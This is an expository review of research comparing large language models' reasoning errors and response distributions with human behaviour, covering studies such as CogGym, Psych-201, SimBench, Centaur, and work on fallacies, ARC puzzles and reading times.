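Some of these biases soon disappeared from newer models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 150 puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave on day 60, on what day is the cave half full? The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59.

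The last column below is the total variation distance between each model's answers and people's, calculated from the percentages in the table:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | – |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.58 |

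The least accurate of the three models was the most human-like, although it gave the tempting wrong answer much more often than people did. ChatGPT-4 was by far the most accurate and the least human-like. It usually wrote out its reasoning, but when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give only a short answer, it still got 88 per cent right, so written reasoning can't be the main reason that bias disappeared. These models are now several generations old, and determining the role of post-training would require a comparison across many more tasks.

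### Which errors remain as models improve

A model can make fewer errors than people but still make the same kinds of errors. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, looked for this using a theory that predicts which fallacies people commit. According to the theory, people treat a statement with several alternatives as a question and new information as a clue to its answer, and then drop alternatives too early.

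In one of its examples, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60 per cent of people say yes, because Sally's king seems to point to the first alternative. But the second could still be true, since Sally could have a king in that case too.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises. They scored each answer on whether it was logically correct and on whether it was the predicted fallacy.

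The measure of general capability was a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. Models with higher ratings were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were predicted fallacies. The rank correlation between rating and share of fallacies was fairly weak, at 0.36, so differences in the models' ranks by rating account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in their ranks by share of fallacies.

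Fallacies can make up a larger share of a model's errors without becoming more frequent. If one model makes 200 errors and another makes 100, and 40 of each model's errors are fallacies, the share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rating and how often it committed fallacies overall.

Reversing the order of the premises turned between 20 and 88 per cent of a model's fallacies into correct answers. Some answers might have changed on any second attempt, but most models' fallacy rates also fell significantly. The order of premises affects people's reasoning too. However, nobody gave the 383 problems to people. The models' errors were compared with those that a theory predicts people will make, so where the theory is wrong, a model is judged human-like for a mistake that people don't make.

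In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from people's mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that more than 1,700 people had attempted. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

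For each wrong answer, the researchers took a short program for the correct rule and had a language model suggest changes to a few of its lines. They ran the changed programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. This worked for 49 per cent of people's wrong attempts, excluding likely misclicks and copied grids.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. About 21 per cent of the reproduced attempts also followed a rule that fit only some of the examples. On the puzzles where the researchers sorted errors into types, 45 per cent of errors came from using the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency in this puzzle.

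People's wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the right ones. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19 per cent shorter than those solutions. Programs produced by the same procedure for correct answers were only 5 per cent shorter, so the procedure explains only part of the difference.

LeGris and colleagues then studied two open-weight models, running one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort. They trained classifiers to distinguish each model's errors from people's using the programs. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random pair of errors, one human and one from the model, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5.

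| Model | Accuracy | How much shorter its programs for wrong answers are than those for correct ones | AUC against people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 0.68–0.77 |

(The last two rows share one published range.)

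People got about 60 per cent of the puzzles right on their first attempt. The models that did worse were the easiest to tell from people. The classifiers couldn't reliably identify the errors of the models that did better. That may partly be because the classifiers had fewer of those errors to learn from. The researchers reproduced 296 wrong attempts for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 1,565 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

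People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. So an accurate model's errors may look human even though it makes them on puzzles that people usually solve.

In a study of everyday cause and effect, the most accurate models were less like people. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Studdiford and Lupyan gave short problems to 142 people and 46 models, then changed single words. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the answer scored as correct is that it gets colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer".

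People answered 71 per cent of the problems correctly. Gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best, got 61 per cent right, and its results across problem types correlated with people's at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90 and 87 per cent right but matched people less well, because they avoided many human mistakes.

Careless clicking doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people answer problems twice, and those who got a problem wrong the first time had about 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again. Some even gave reasons for their wrong answers.

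These results are compatible with those for ARC because Studdiford and Lupyan compared people's and models' results on all the problems, including those answered correctly, while the classifiers used only errors. As with images, a model that is nearly always right can't match people's pattern of successes and failures, but its few mistakes may still be typical human ones.

### What counts as an error

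Each of these studies needs a standard for telling correct reasoning from errors. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* uses a common one, counting reasoning as rational if it follows the rules of logic and probability. By this standard, accepting the argument about roses is clearly a mistake, but other cases are harder to judge.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave people a three-sentence story in which coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. 79 per cent said the coffee gets colder, which was the answer marked correct. When the coffee was changed to stew, fewer than 1 per cent gave that answer. It seems odd to say that over 99 per cent of readers misunderstood such a short story. They may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, since stories don't usually mention a stove for no reason. A human-like system should respond differently to coffee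 and stew, whether or not we call the popular answer about the stew an error.

Some reasonable answers also count as wrong under the ARC key. About 1.7 per cent of the wrong attempts that LeGris and colleagues reproduced followed a rule that fits every example but gives a different result for the final grid. They acknowledge that such a rule is arguably as good as the intended one.

*When it all falls down*, a study of intuitive physics and spatial ability, argues that it makes no sense to call a judgement about a block tower an error if it was reasonable given the viewer's uncertainty. The study therefore used only towers for which more than 55 per cent of people in a pilot agreed with the simulation. This makes the answer key fairer as a test of ability, but it excludes the towers that best distinguish people from an exact simulation.

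The standard matters even more in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), by Vitali and Banaji, which builds on experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. In one experiment, participants considered a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. They estimated which was the pilot, then updated their estimates after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Most started from the fact that more pilots are men and combined it with the new information roughly as probability theory requires.

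After some unrelated questions, the participants read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, and tended to score it below the midpoint, even though they had just used the same kind of reasoning about pilots. Cao and colleagues called this Bayesian hypocrisy, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities.

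Vitali and Banaji ran the procedure 840 times each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2024 and 2025. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Like people, the models gave disapproving ratings, but theirs were harsher and varied less. In a related experiment, the standard deviation of the average rating was 1.41 for people, 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Claude. People were more lenient when Person X made a similar claim about butchers or construction workers, but the models weren't.

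It is doubtful that the models were being inconsistent in the way people were. Let $m$ be the probability that someone is a doctor and not a nurse before we know what they did, $a$ the share of doctors who perform surgery, and $b$ the share of nurses who do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who performed surgery is a doctor is

$$\frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)b}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.7 for the man and 0.3 for the woman, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.05. The result is 96 per cent for the man and 81 per cent for the woman, so Person X is right. But if $b$ is 0, the result is 100 per cent for both, and Person X is wrong.

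When Vitali and Banaji asked the models directly in another experiment, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0 in at least 99 per cent of runs. If so, the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors, and a low accuracy rating is consistent with the models' own estimates. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against people, who tended to think that some nurses perform surgery. People and models gave similar ratings, but those ratings could be an error for people and not for the models.

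### Biases as faults or as sensible shortcuts

A bias is a fault in reasoning if logic and probability set the standard, but many psychologists think biases result from sensible ways of using limited time and memory. Suppose someone hears 100 arguments in everyday life, and belief and logic lead to the same verdict on 90 of them. Judging by belief takes five seconds per argument and gets 90 right in about eight minutes. Checking the logic takes a minute per argument and gets 98 right, but needs an hour and 40 minutes. The shortcut is the better choice for most purposes.

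If a psychologist tests people on arguments where belief and logic conflict half the time, someone who judges each argument by whether its conclusion is believable will get only 50 per cent right. Researchers need such conflicts to detect belief bias, but a test with so many of them makes this shortcut look much worse than it is in daily life.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that language models could have acquired content effects for a similar reason. Most of what people write is believable, so favoring believable conclusions helps a model predict text. The other explanation they consider is that models simply copy the faulty reasoning in their training data.

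If biases come from limited resources, people and models should make fewer errors when they have more time. There is some evidence for this. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the 15 per cent of people who took longest over the card problem did better than chance with realistic rules. But these people may have been more able or more interested to begin with. A second group, who could earn a bonus for correct answers, did no better than the first.

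The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B is more direct, because it gave the same model different amounts of computation. With less computation, the model adopted simpler rules and its accuracy fell from 72 to 25 per cent. LeGris and colleagues think that people, too, settle for a rule that is good enough. When people's wrong rules fitted only some of the examples, they were more likely to fit the first ones than the last, as we would expect if people stop checking early. However, puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first, which could produce the same pattern.

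Lack of time doesn't fully explain these errors. In earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the card problem with an arbitrary rule, although they presumably knew the logic it requires. Haste is also unlikely to explain why people overestimate the effect of mass on falling objects, since they make the same mistake when holding the objects. Expecting heavier objects to fall faster could still be a useful rule of thumb, because a stone does fall faster than a feather in air. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* argues more broadly that the classic errors in intuitive physics either come from how experiments are set up or are generally compatible with acting effectively in the world.

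The two views are often compatible. Judging by belief can be a good policy overall and still give the wrong answer about roses. How the errors change with circumstances matters more for a claim of human likeness. If people make fewer mistakes when they have more time, a human-like system should too, and a system that makes the same mistakes however long it has resembles people only when they are rushed.

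### Whether AI systems should copy human errors

One objection is that AI systems should not reproduce human errors. A system that helps doctors or judges should reason correctly, and training it to commit fallacies would defeat its purpose.

But researchers can measure an error without endorsing it. A researcher who reports that 60 per cent of people think Mary has an ace isn't recommending that conclusion. If a model avoids the fallacy, the researcher can say that it is less human-like on this problem but reasons better. Measuring errors can even help remove them, and Richardson and colleagues suggest using predicted fallacies as training examples to make models less prone to them.

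Ying and colleagues think that whether a system should share a human bias depends on what the system is for. They want to keep harmful racial and gender prejudices out of AI systems. But they point out that people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains strongly affects economic decisions, so a simulation of consumers that left it out would make poor predictions. They also think a system with no human biases could be harder to work with.

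A system can also predict errors without making them. A logic tutor should know that the argument about roses is invalid and that many students will accept it. Evaluators could test the tutor's reasoning by having it judge the argument, and its understanding of students by having it estimate how many of them will get it wrong.

Ying and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks include both human data and "bias-free" labels whenever feasible. For the argument about roses, the benchmark would give the label "invalid" and the percentage of people who accept the argument. Developers of a reasoning assistant could use the label, and researchers who simulate human participants could use the percentage.

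The proposal works best for questions with an external label, which a question about blame may not have. Even a question about probability can have more than one bias-free answer. Person X's statement, for example, is correct if some nurses perform surgery and incorrect if none do. A benchmark should therefore state the standard and assumptions behind each label, such as "invalid in classical logic" or "correct by Bayes' rule if 5 per cent of nurses perform surgery".

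## Whether more capable models respond more like people

If models that score better against answer keys also responded more like people, researchers could use those scores to rank how human-like models are, without collecting human responses. Studies of single tasks have found mixed results. Two much larger comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree. CogGym found that bigger models match human responses more closely, while Psych-201 found that training a model to be a useful assistant makes the match worse.

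### The CogGym experiments

Wu and colleagues collected experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning, such as working out what someone wants or who is to blame for an accident. These ran on many kinds of software, so an AI agent converted each one into a standard file containing the instructions, trials and original participants' responses. A researcher compared the result with the original and sent it back for correction until the two matched, which took about an hour per experiment. The team also asked the original authors whether any remaining differences could affect how participants behave. Each file produces a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both get the same instructions and answer options.

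Fifty models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, each answered every trial ten times. The main measure of fit is $R^2$, the squared correlation between people's average responses and the model's. Each rating-scale item contributes one pair of averages, while each multiple-choice option contributes the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's runs that did.

$R^2$ can be high even when a model's ratings differ from people's. If people rate three acts 20, 40 and 60 and a model rates them 50, 60 and 70, $R^2$ is 1, even though the model's ratings are all higher and closer together. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between response distributions, using earth mover's distance for ratings and a Jensen–Shannon measure for choices. They rescaled both to run from 0 (identical) to 1.

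| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's $R^2$ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reliability ceiling for $R^2$ | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| $R^2$ of random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model's divergence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Divergence between two halves of the participants | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Divergence of a uniform distribution | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest $R^2$ in all three columns, but its 0.43 for video is doubtful. Its $R^2$ was 0.23 on the 62 video experiments with enough human data to estimate reliability. If it completed all 85 video experiments, then to reach 0.43 it would have to average about 0.97 on the other 23, which is above the human ceiling. On the corresponding subsets, its $R^2$ stays at 0.59 for text and falls only from 0.58 to 0.53 for images.

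A poor fit could also come from noisy human data or mistakes in the conversion. To check, Wu and colleagues picked 15 experiments at random and ran the converted versions with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages matched the original ones with a mean $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise and conversion mistakes therefore don't explain most of the gap, but 0.84 is a more realistic target than 0.93 because it allows for differences between groups of participants. In three of the 15 experiments, the model came closer to the original data than the new participants did.

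The models might also have seen the experiments in training. When shown the materials without identifying details, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title of the paper for 29 of 175 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models didn't fit people's responses significantly better on experiments whose titles they came closer to naming. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could have learned from a paper's results without being able to recall its title.

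Some of the differences between models' and people's responses seem to reflect a lack of ability in the models. In one experiment, participants saw an object under a cloth and chose which of two uncovered objects it was. When the object was a bicycle, 97 per cent of participants recognised it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table on every run. A more capable model would presumably do better on this task and so respond more like people.

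Other differences between models' and people's answers have little to do with ability. Eleven people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 18 per cent said yes, but three leading models said yes on every run because all the numbers are odd. That reason is sound, but people also seem to have considered other patterns, such as numbers in the teens and thirties, and it isn't obvious that a more capable model would do the same.

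### Stated and sampled distributions

For the divergence measure, Wu and colleagues asked the models to estimate what share of a group of people would give each answer. They didn't use the models' own answers because these vary far less than people's. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 showed 72 per cent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent and Claude Opus 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the model states how it expects people's answers to be distributed or the distribution is sampled from the model's own repeated runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text, the median divergence from people is 0.11 with stated distributions and 0.29 with sampled ones, which is about as far from people as a uniform distribution. The model can predict fairly well how people will disagree, but its own answers don't vary in the same way across runs.

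A stated distribution is therefore evidence of knowledge about people. Like the logic tutor described earlier, a model can predict people's answers without responding as they do.

### Fit and size

Among the models with published sizes, larger ones fit people better, with a correlation between size and $R^2$ of 0.81 on text. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are typical, with an $R^2$ of 0.12 at 2 billion parameters, 0.30 at 4 billion, 0.35 at 9 billion and 0.49 at 35 billion. Newer models also fit better, but mostly because they tend to be larger. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, release date made no significant difference for text or images.

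Fit has improved much more slowly than scores in science, mathematics and coding, which are close to their maximum on the benchmarks used for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is far better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4o from 2024, yet their $R^2$ on text is almost the same (0.51 and 0.52). On images, $R^2$ rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models very effectively where a computer can check the answers, which it cannot do for judgements about blame.

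Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training data too. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, avoided this problem with 85 base models, meaning models trained only to predict text. The models shared a design and a source of training text but used between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations in training. The researchers measured each model's loss $L$, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to what people actually did. The loss followed the training computation $C$ closely:

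$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha,$$

with a negative $\beta$. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Computation explained 97 per cent of the variation in loss on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, and 85 per cent on an international survey of values.

This is good evidence that scale itself helps, but there were exceptions. Larger models were no better at matching people's aversion to risk, or their tendency to apply what they learned about rewards in one task to a related one. Even after additional training on human data, larger models did no better than smaller ones on these tasks. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) similarly reports that larger models came closer to people's ratings of meaning, but that size made no difference to how well they matched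 the brain patterns associated with emotion and causality.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using answer keys as a shortcut to judging human-likeness. It tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's responses in 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 means no better than a uniform distribution and 100 means a perfect match. Across eight of the models, this score correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning scored against an answer key. The correlation with a test of advanced mathematics was only 0.48, though with eight models that figure is very uncertain.

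A correlation like 0.94 means that the key ranked these eight models in nearly the right order, but it doesn't measure how closely any of them resembles people. The best model scored 40.8, so it was nearer to the uniform distribution than to the human one. The post-trained models also stated their distributions, and a model that knows more about the world should be better at predicting people whether or not it responds like them. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0.

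### Predicting 26 million responses

The second large comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method. It introduces Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, the person presses one key if a string of letters, such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk", is an English word and another key if it isn't.

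The model reads the transcript up to a response and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Its loss for that response is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{response} \mid \text{transcript so far}).$$

Suppose 60 in 100 people press the first key. A model that gives this key a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is barely worse, but one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. The measure heavily penalises a model for being nearly certain when people differ.

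Binz and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns them into assistants or reasoning models. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every pairing. The average difference, measured by Cohen's $d$ (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These differences are below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, but they appeared in all three model families and in every type of experiment. They were largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

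Overconfidence can explain at most part of this difference. Post-trained models tend to concentrate their probability on one answer, but that alone would not change which answer they rate most likely, so they would predict people's choices correctly as often as the base models. On the experiments with a fixed set of choices, they did so less often. Post-training must therefore have changed which answers the models favoured, as well as how strongly.

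The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat layout, which Binz and colleagues left out. When they added it, the models did even worse.

The gap is widening. In the Qwen family, the average $d$ for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5, while base models kept improving. Companies mostly offer their post-trained models to the public, so people simulating participants will often be using the less suitable version.

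Many researchers try to make up for this by giving the model a persona. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before the transcript that gave the real participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference, with $d$ between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

The result applies to predictions about individuals, so a persona could still move a model's average answers closer to those of a group. The models could also see the participant's earlier responses, which may already have contained most of the useful information in the persona. A persona might help more when it is the only information available, though Hu and colleagues found that models were worse at predicting specific groups than the general population, especially groups defined by religious practice.

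### Training on what people do

Post-training usually rewards answers that people approve of or that a computer can verify, but it can also use human behaviour as the target. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, the forerunner of Psych-201, with data from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On tasks in Psych-201 that were not part of this training, the model predicted people better than it had before the training (average $d$ = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the average loss from ordinary post-training.

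*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar result for written answers. Training two smaller models on what people had written on online forums made their responses substantially harder for a separate classifier to tell apart from human ones. Training the models to produce answers that people prefer had not reliably had this effect, and sometimes made the responses less human-like.

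But Centaur's advantage doesn't hold on every test. In SimBench it scored 8.5, higher than its base model but well below the 16.6 of Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. In CogGym its $R^2$ on text was 0.42, against 0.48 for Meta's version. CogGym requires answers in a strict computer format, which may suit a model trained to follow instructions better than one trained on transcripts. Centaur may also have learned patterns specific to the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, many of which ask people to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards.

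*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) objects that Centaur never takes part in an experiment, but only reads a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. This fairly describes the likelihood measure, in which the earlier responses in the transcript come from a person. A model that predicts each next response well might still drift away from human behaviour if it had to continue from its own responses, because it would soon be in situations that no participant reached. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) instead criticises Centaur's process, arguing that it models behaviour without modelling cognition.

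### How both results can be true

CogGym and Psych-201 compare different models. Apart from Centaur, every model in CogGym has had post-training, so its trend compares small assistants with large ones. Psych-201 compares each assistant with the base model it came from. If a small base model scores 30 on some scale of fit and a large one scores 50, and post-training lowers those scores by 2 and 5 points, the assistants score 28 and 45. The larger assistant still scores higher than the smaller one, although each scores lower than its base model.

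The two collections also measure different things. CogGym's $R^2$ is based on average answers and its divergence measure on stated distributions, while Psych-201 uses the probability a model gives to each response. An overconfident model can do well on stated distributions if the ones it gives reflect disagreement among people, but still have a high loss on Psych-201 because of its own probabilities.

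SimBench includes both base and post-trained models, and the effect of post-training depends on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

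Part of the benefit of instruction tuning may come from how Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions. They took the base models' distributions from token probabilities but asked the instruction-tuned models to state their distributions, which gave the instruction-tuned models much better scores than their token probabilities would have.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used token probabilities for both base and post-trained models, and still found that the effect of post-training varied. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over how to divide a sum of money. In each comparison, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions.

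| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Games of several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The post-trained models even won in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, they led 61 to 32 in that round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. In games played once, people's choices are fairly close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and react to each other's bluffs, and standard theory predicts their choices poorly. In the three games with free-form messages, people played against language models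 without being told, so play between two people might differ somewhat.

These results suggest another reason why the findings from CogGym and Psych-201 seem to conflict. The questions in CogGym and SimBench are self-contained, much like a game played once. Most responses in Psych-201 come after a long record of the same person's choices, and base models may be better at using such a record. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could remove the earlier responses from the Psych-201 transcripts and check whether the base models' advantage disappears.

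### Whether models are too good to be human-like

Wu and colleagues reject the idea that models fit people poorly in CogGym because they reason better than people, and conclude that there is no sign of superhuman models being less human-like. Only 11 of their experiments reported accuracy. In those, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better the model did relative to people, the more closely its average responses matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.72.

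However, we should expect this correlation whenever people are mostly right. As explained earlier, if a person is right with probability $p$ and a model with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + q(2p-1).$$

Each extra point of accuracy changes agreement by $2p - 1$ points, where $p$ is the fraction of the time people are right. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy when people are right more than half the time and falls when they are right less than half the time.

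| Model's accuracy | Agreement if people are 90% right | Agreement if people are 20% right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 38% |
| 90% | 82% | 26% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people perform almost as well as possible. In such a collection, a more accurate model will tend to look more human-like even if it makes entirely different errors from people. The 11 experiments are only 4 per cent of the total, and on average the model did no better than people on them, so they provide little evidence about models that outperform people. On puzzles that most people get wrong, such as those Hagendorff and colleagues used, greater accuracy clearly made models less human-like.

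Wu and colleagues have a better reply for the rest of the collection. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model can't do better than people at them. If it assigns blame differently from almost everyone, superior ability doesn't explain the difference. A model may still be more literal or more systematic than people. In one question, a character is asked whether his new laptop was expensive and says that it cost \$51. Participants put only about 19 per cent of their probability on exactly \$51. They put most of the rest on much higher prices and on the round number of \$50, apparently because they suspected a loose or non-literal answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro put all of its probability on \$51 every time.

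### Reading times

Developers first train language models to predict text, and the effect of being better than people is easier to see on this task. People read a word faster when they expect it. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$, and test whether surprisal calculated from a model's probabilities helps predict how long people spend on each word.

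Until about 2021, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave better predictions of reading times. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) show that the relationship has since reversed. As models within one family become more accurate, their fit to reading times first improves and then gets worse. The pattern appears both when readers press a key to reveal each word and when researchers track their eyes. Vision models show a similar rise and fall in their fit to the brain.

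Oh and Linzen's explanation is that the models memorise too much. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Someone reading "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" may not know the last word in advance. If they give "Tupelo" a probability of 1 per cent, its surprisal is 6.6 bits. If a model gives it 90 per cent, its surprisal is 0.15 bits, so the model predicts that people will read the word quickly, but they slow down. Larger models underestimate people's surprise at names like this more than smaller ones do.

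Models also have a much better memory for what they have just read. They can give a probability close to 1 to each word of a repeated passage, whereas people read a repeated passage only moderately faster. People struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and models have much less trouble. People reading "The old man the boat" take "man" for a noun and have to start again when the sentence stops making sense. Models predict only a slight delay, perhaps because they can keep both readings available.

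Researchers have tested the explanation by making models worse. Models trained on less text match reading times better, and the match is best at about two billion tokens (words or parts of words). In most studies that tried it, giving more weight to recent words than to distant ones also improved the match. Training on biology or physics textbooks at first improves the match with readers who know the subject, but further training makes it worse.

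These experiments make the explanation plausible, but training on less text changes many things besides how many facts a model remembers. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and propose more direct experiments, such as asking readers whether they knew where Elvis was born and comparing the reading times of those who did and those who didn't. If the explanation is right, then once a model knows and remembers more than human readers do, a better score for predicting text is evidence against the model being like them.

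### Behaviour without answer options

In nearly all of these comparisons, people choose from a list or give a rating or short response, but much of what they do outside a laboratory has no such format. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) proposes a way to compare longer texts. A program counts how often each of many linguistic features occurs in every text, and the researchers measure the distance between the distributions of these counts for human and model texts. The method does not require a text to be correct or to resemble any particular human text.

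*A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the idea to online shopping, answering open questions and moving around a city. It compares models with large records of what people did, using measures of rationality, consistency and diversity. Even the best model was far from behaving like real users. Rationality is risky to include in a test of likeness because shoppers often buy things on impulse, so a simulated shopper that never does should score lower.

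## When different responses do not show different abilities

People lose track of long sentences, overlook faint details and choose poor answers when a list offers no good one. By the definition used so far, a system that avoids these errors is less human-like. But many of these errors come from limits on memory, eyesight or the response format and have little to do with what people know. A machine without those limits could know the same things and respond differently, or it could fail a test because of a limit of its own. Someone who cares about ability can therefore object to using human errors as the target.

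### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, bases this objection on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind an ability. Performance is how the system behaves when it uses that knowledge. Two people can respond very differently without being deeply different, as when people disagreed about the colors of The Dress, a dress in a widely shared photograph.

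Many English speakers stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", though they know all the grammar it requires. They run out of memory before they reach the last verb. But an English speaker who never learned Mandarin wouldn't understand a Mandarin sentence even with a better memory.

Linguists attribute the first failure to overloaded memory, which explains the pattern of difficulty much better than a missing rule of grammar does. According to *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), the difficulty grows with each level of nesting and changes if a pronoun replaces the innermost noun. For example, "The song the singer I know wrote is popular" is easier to follow than "The song the singer the dentist knows wrote is popular", although the structure is the same.

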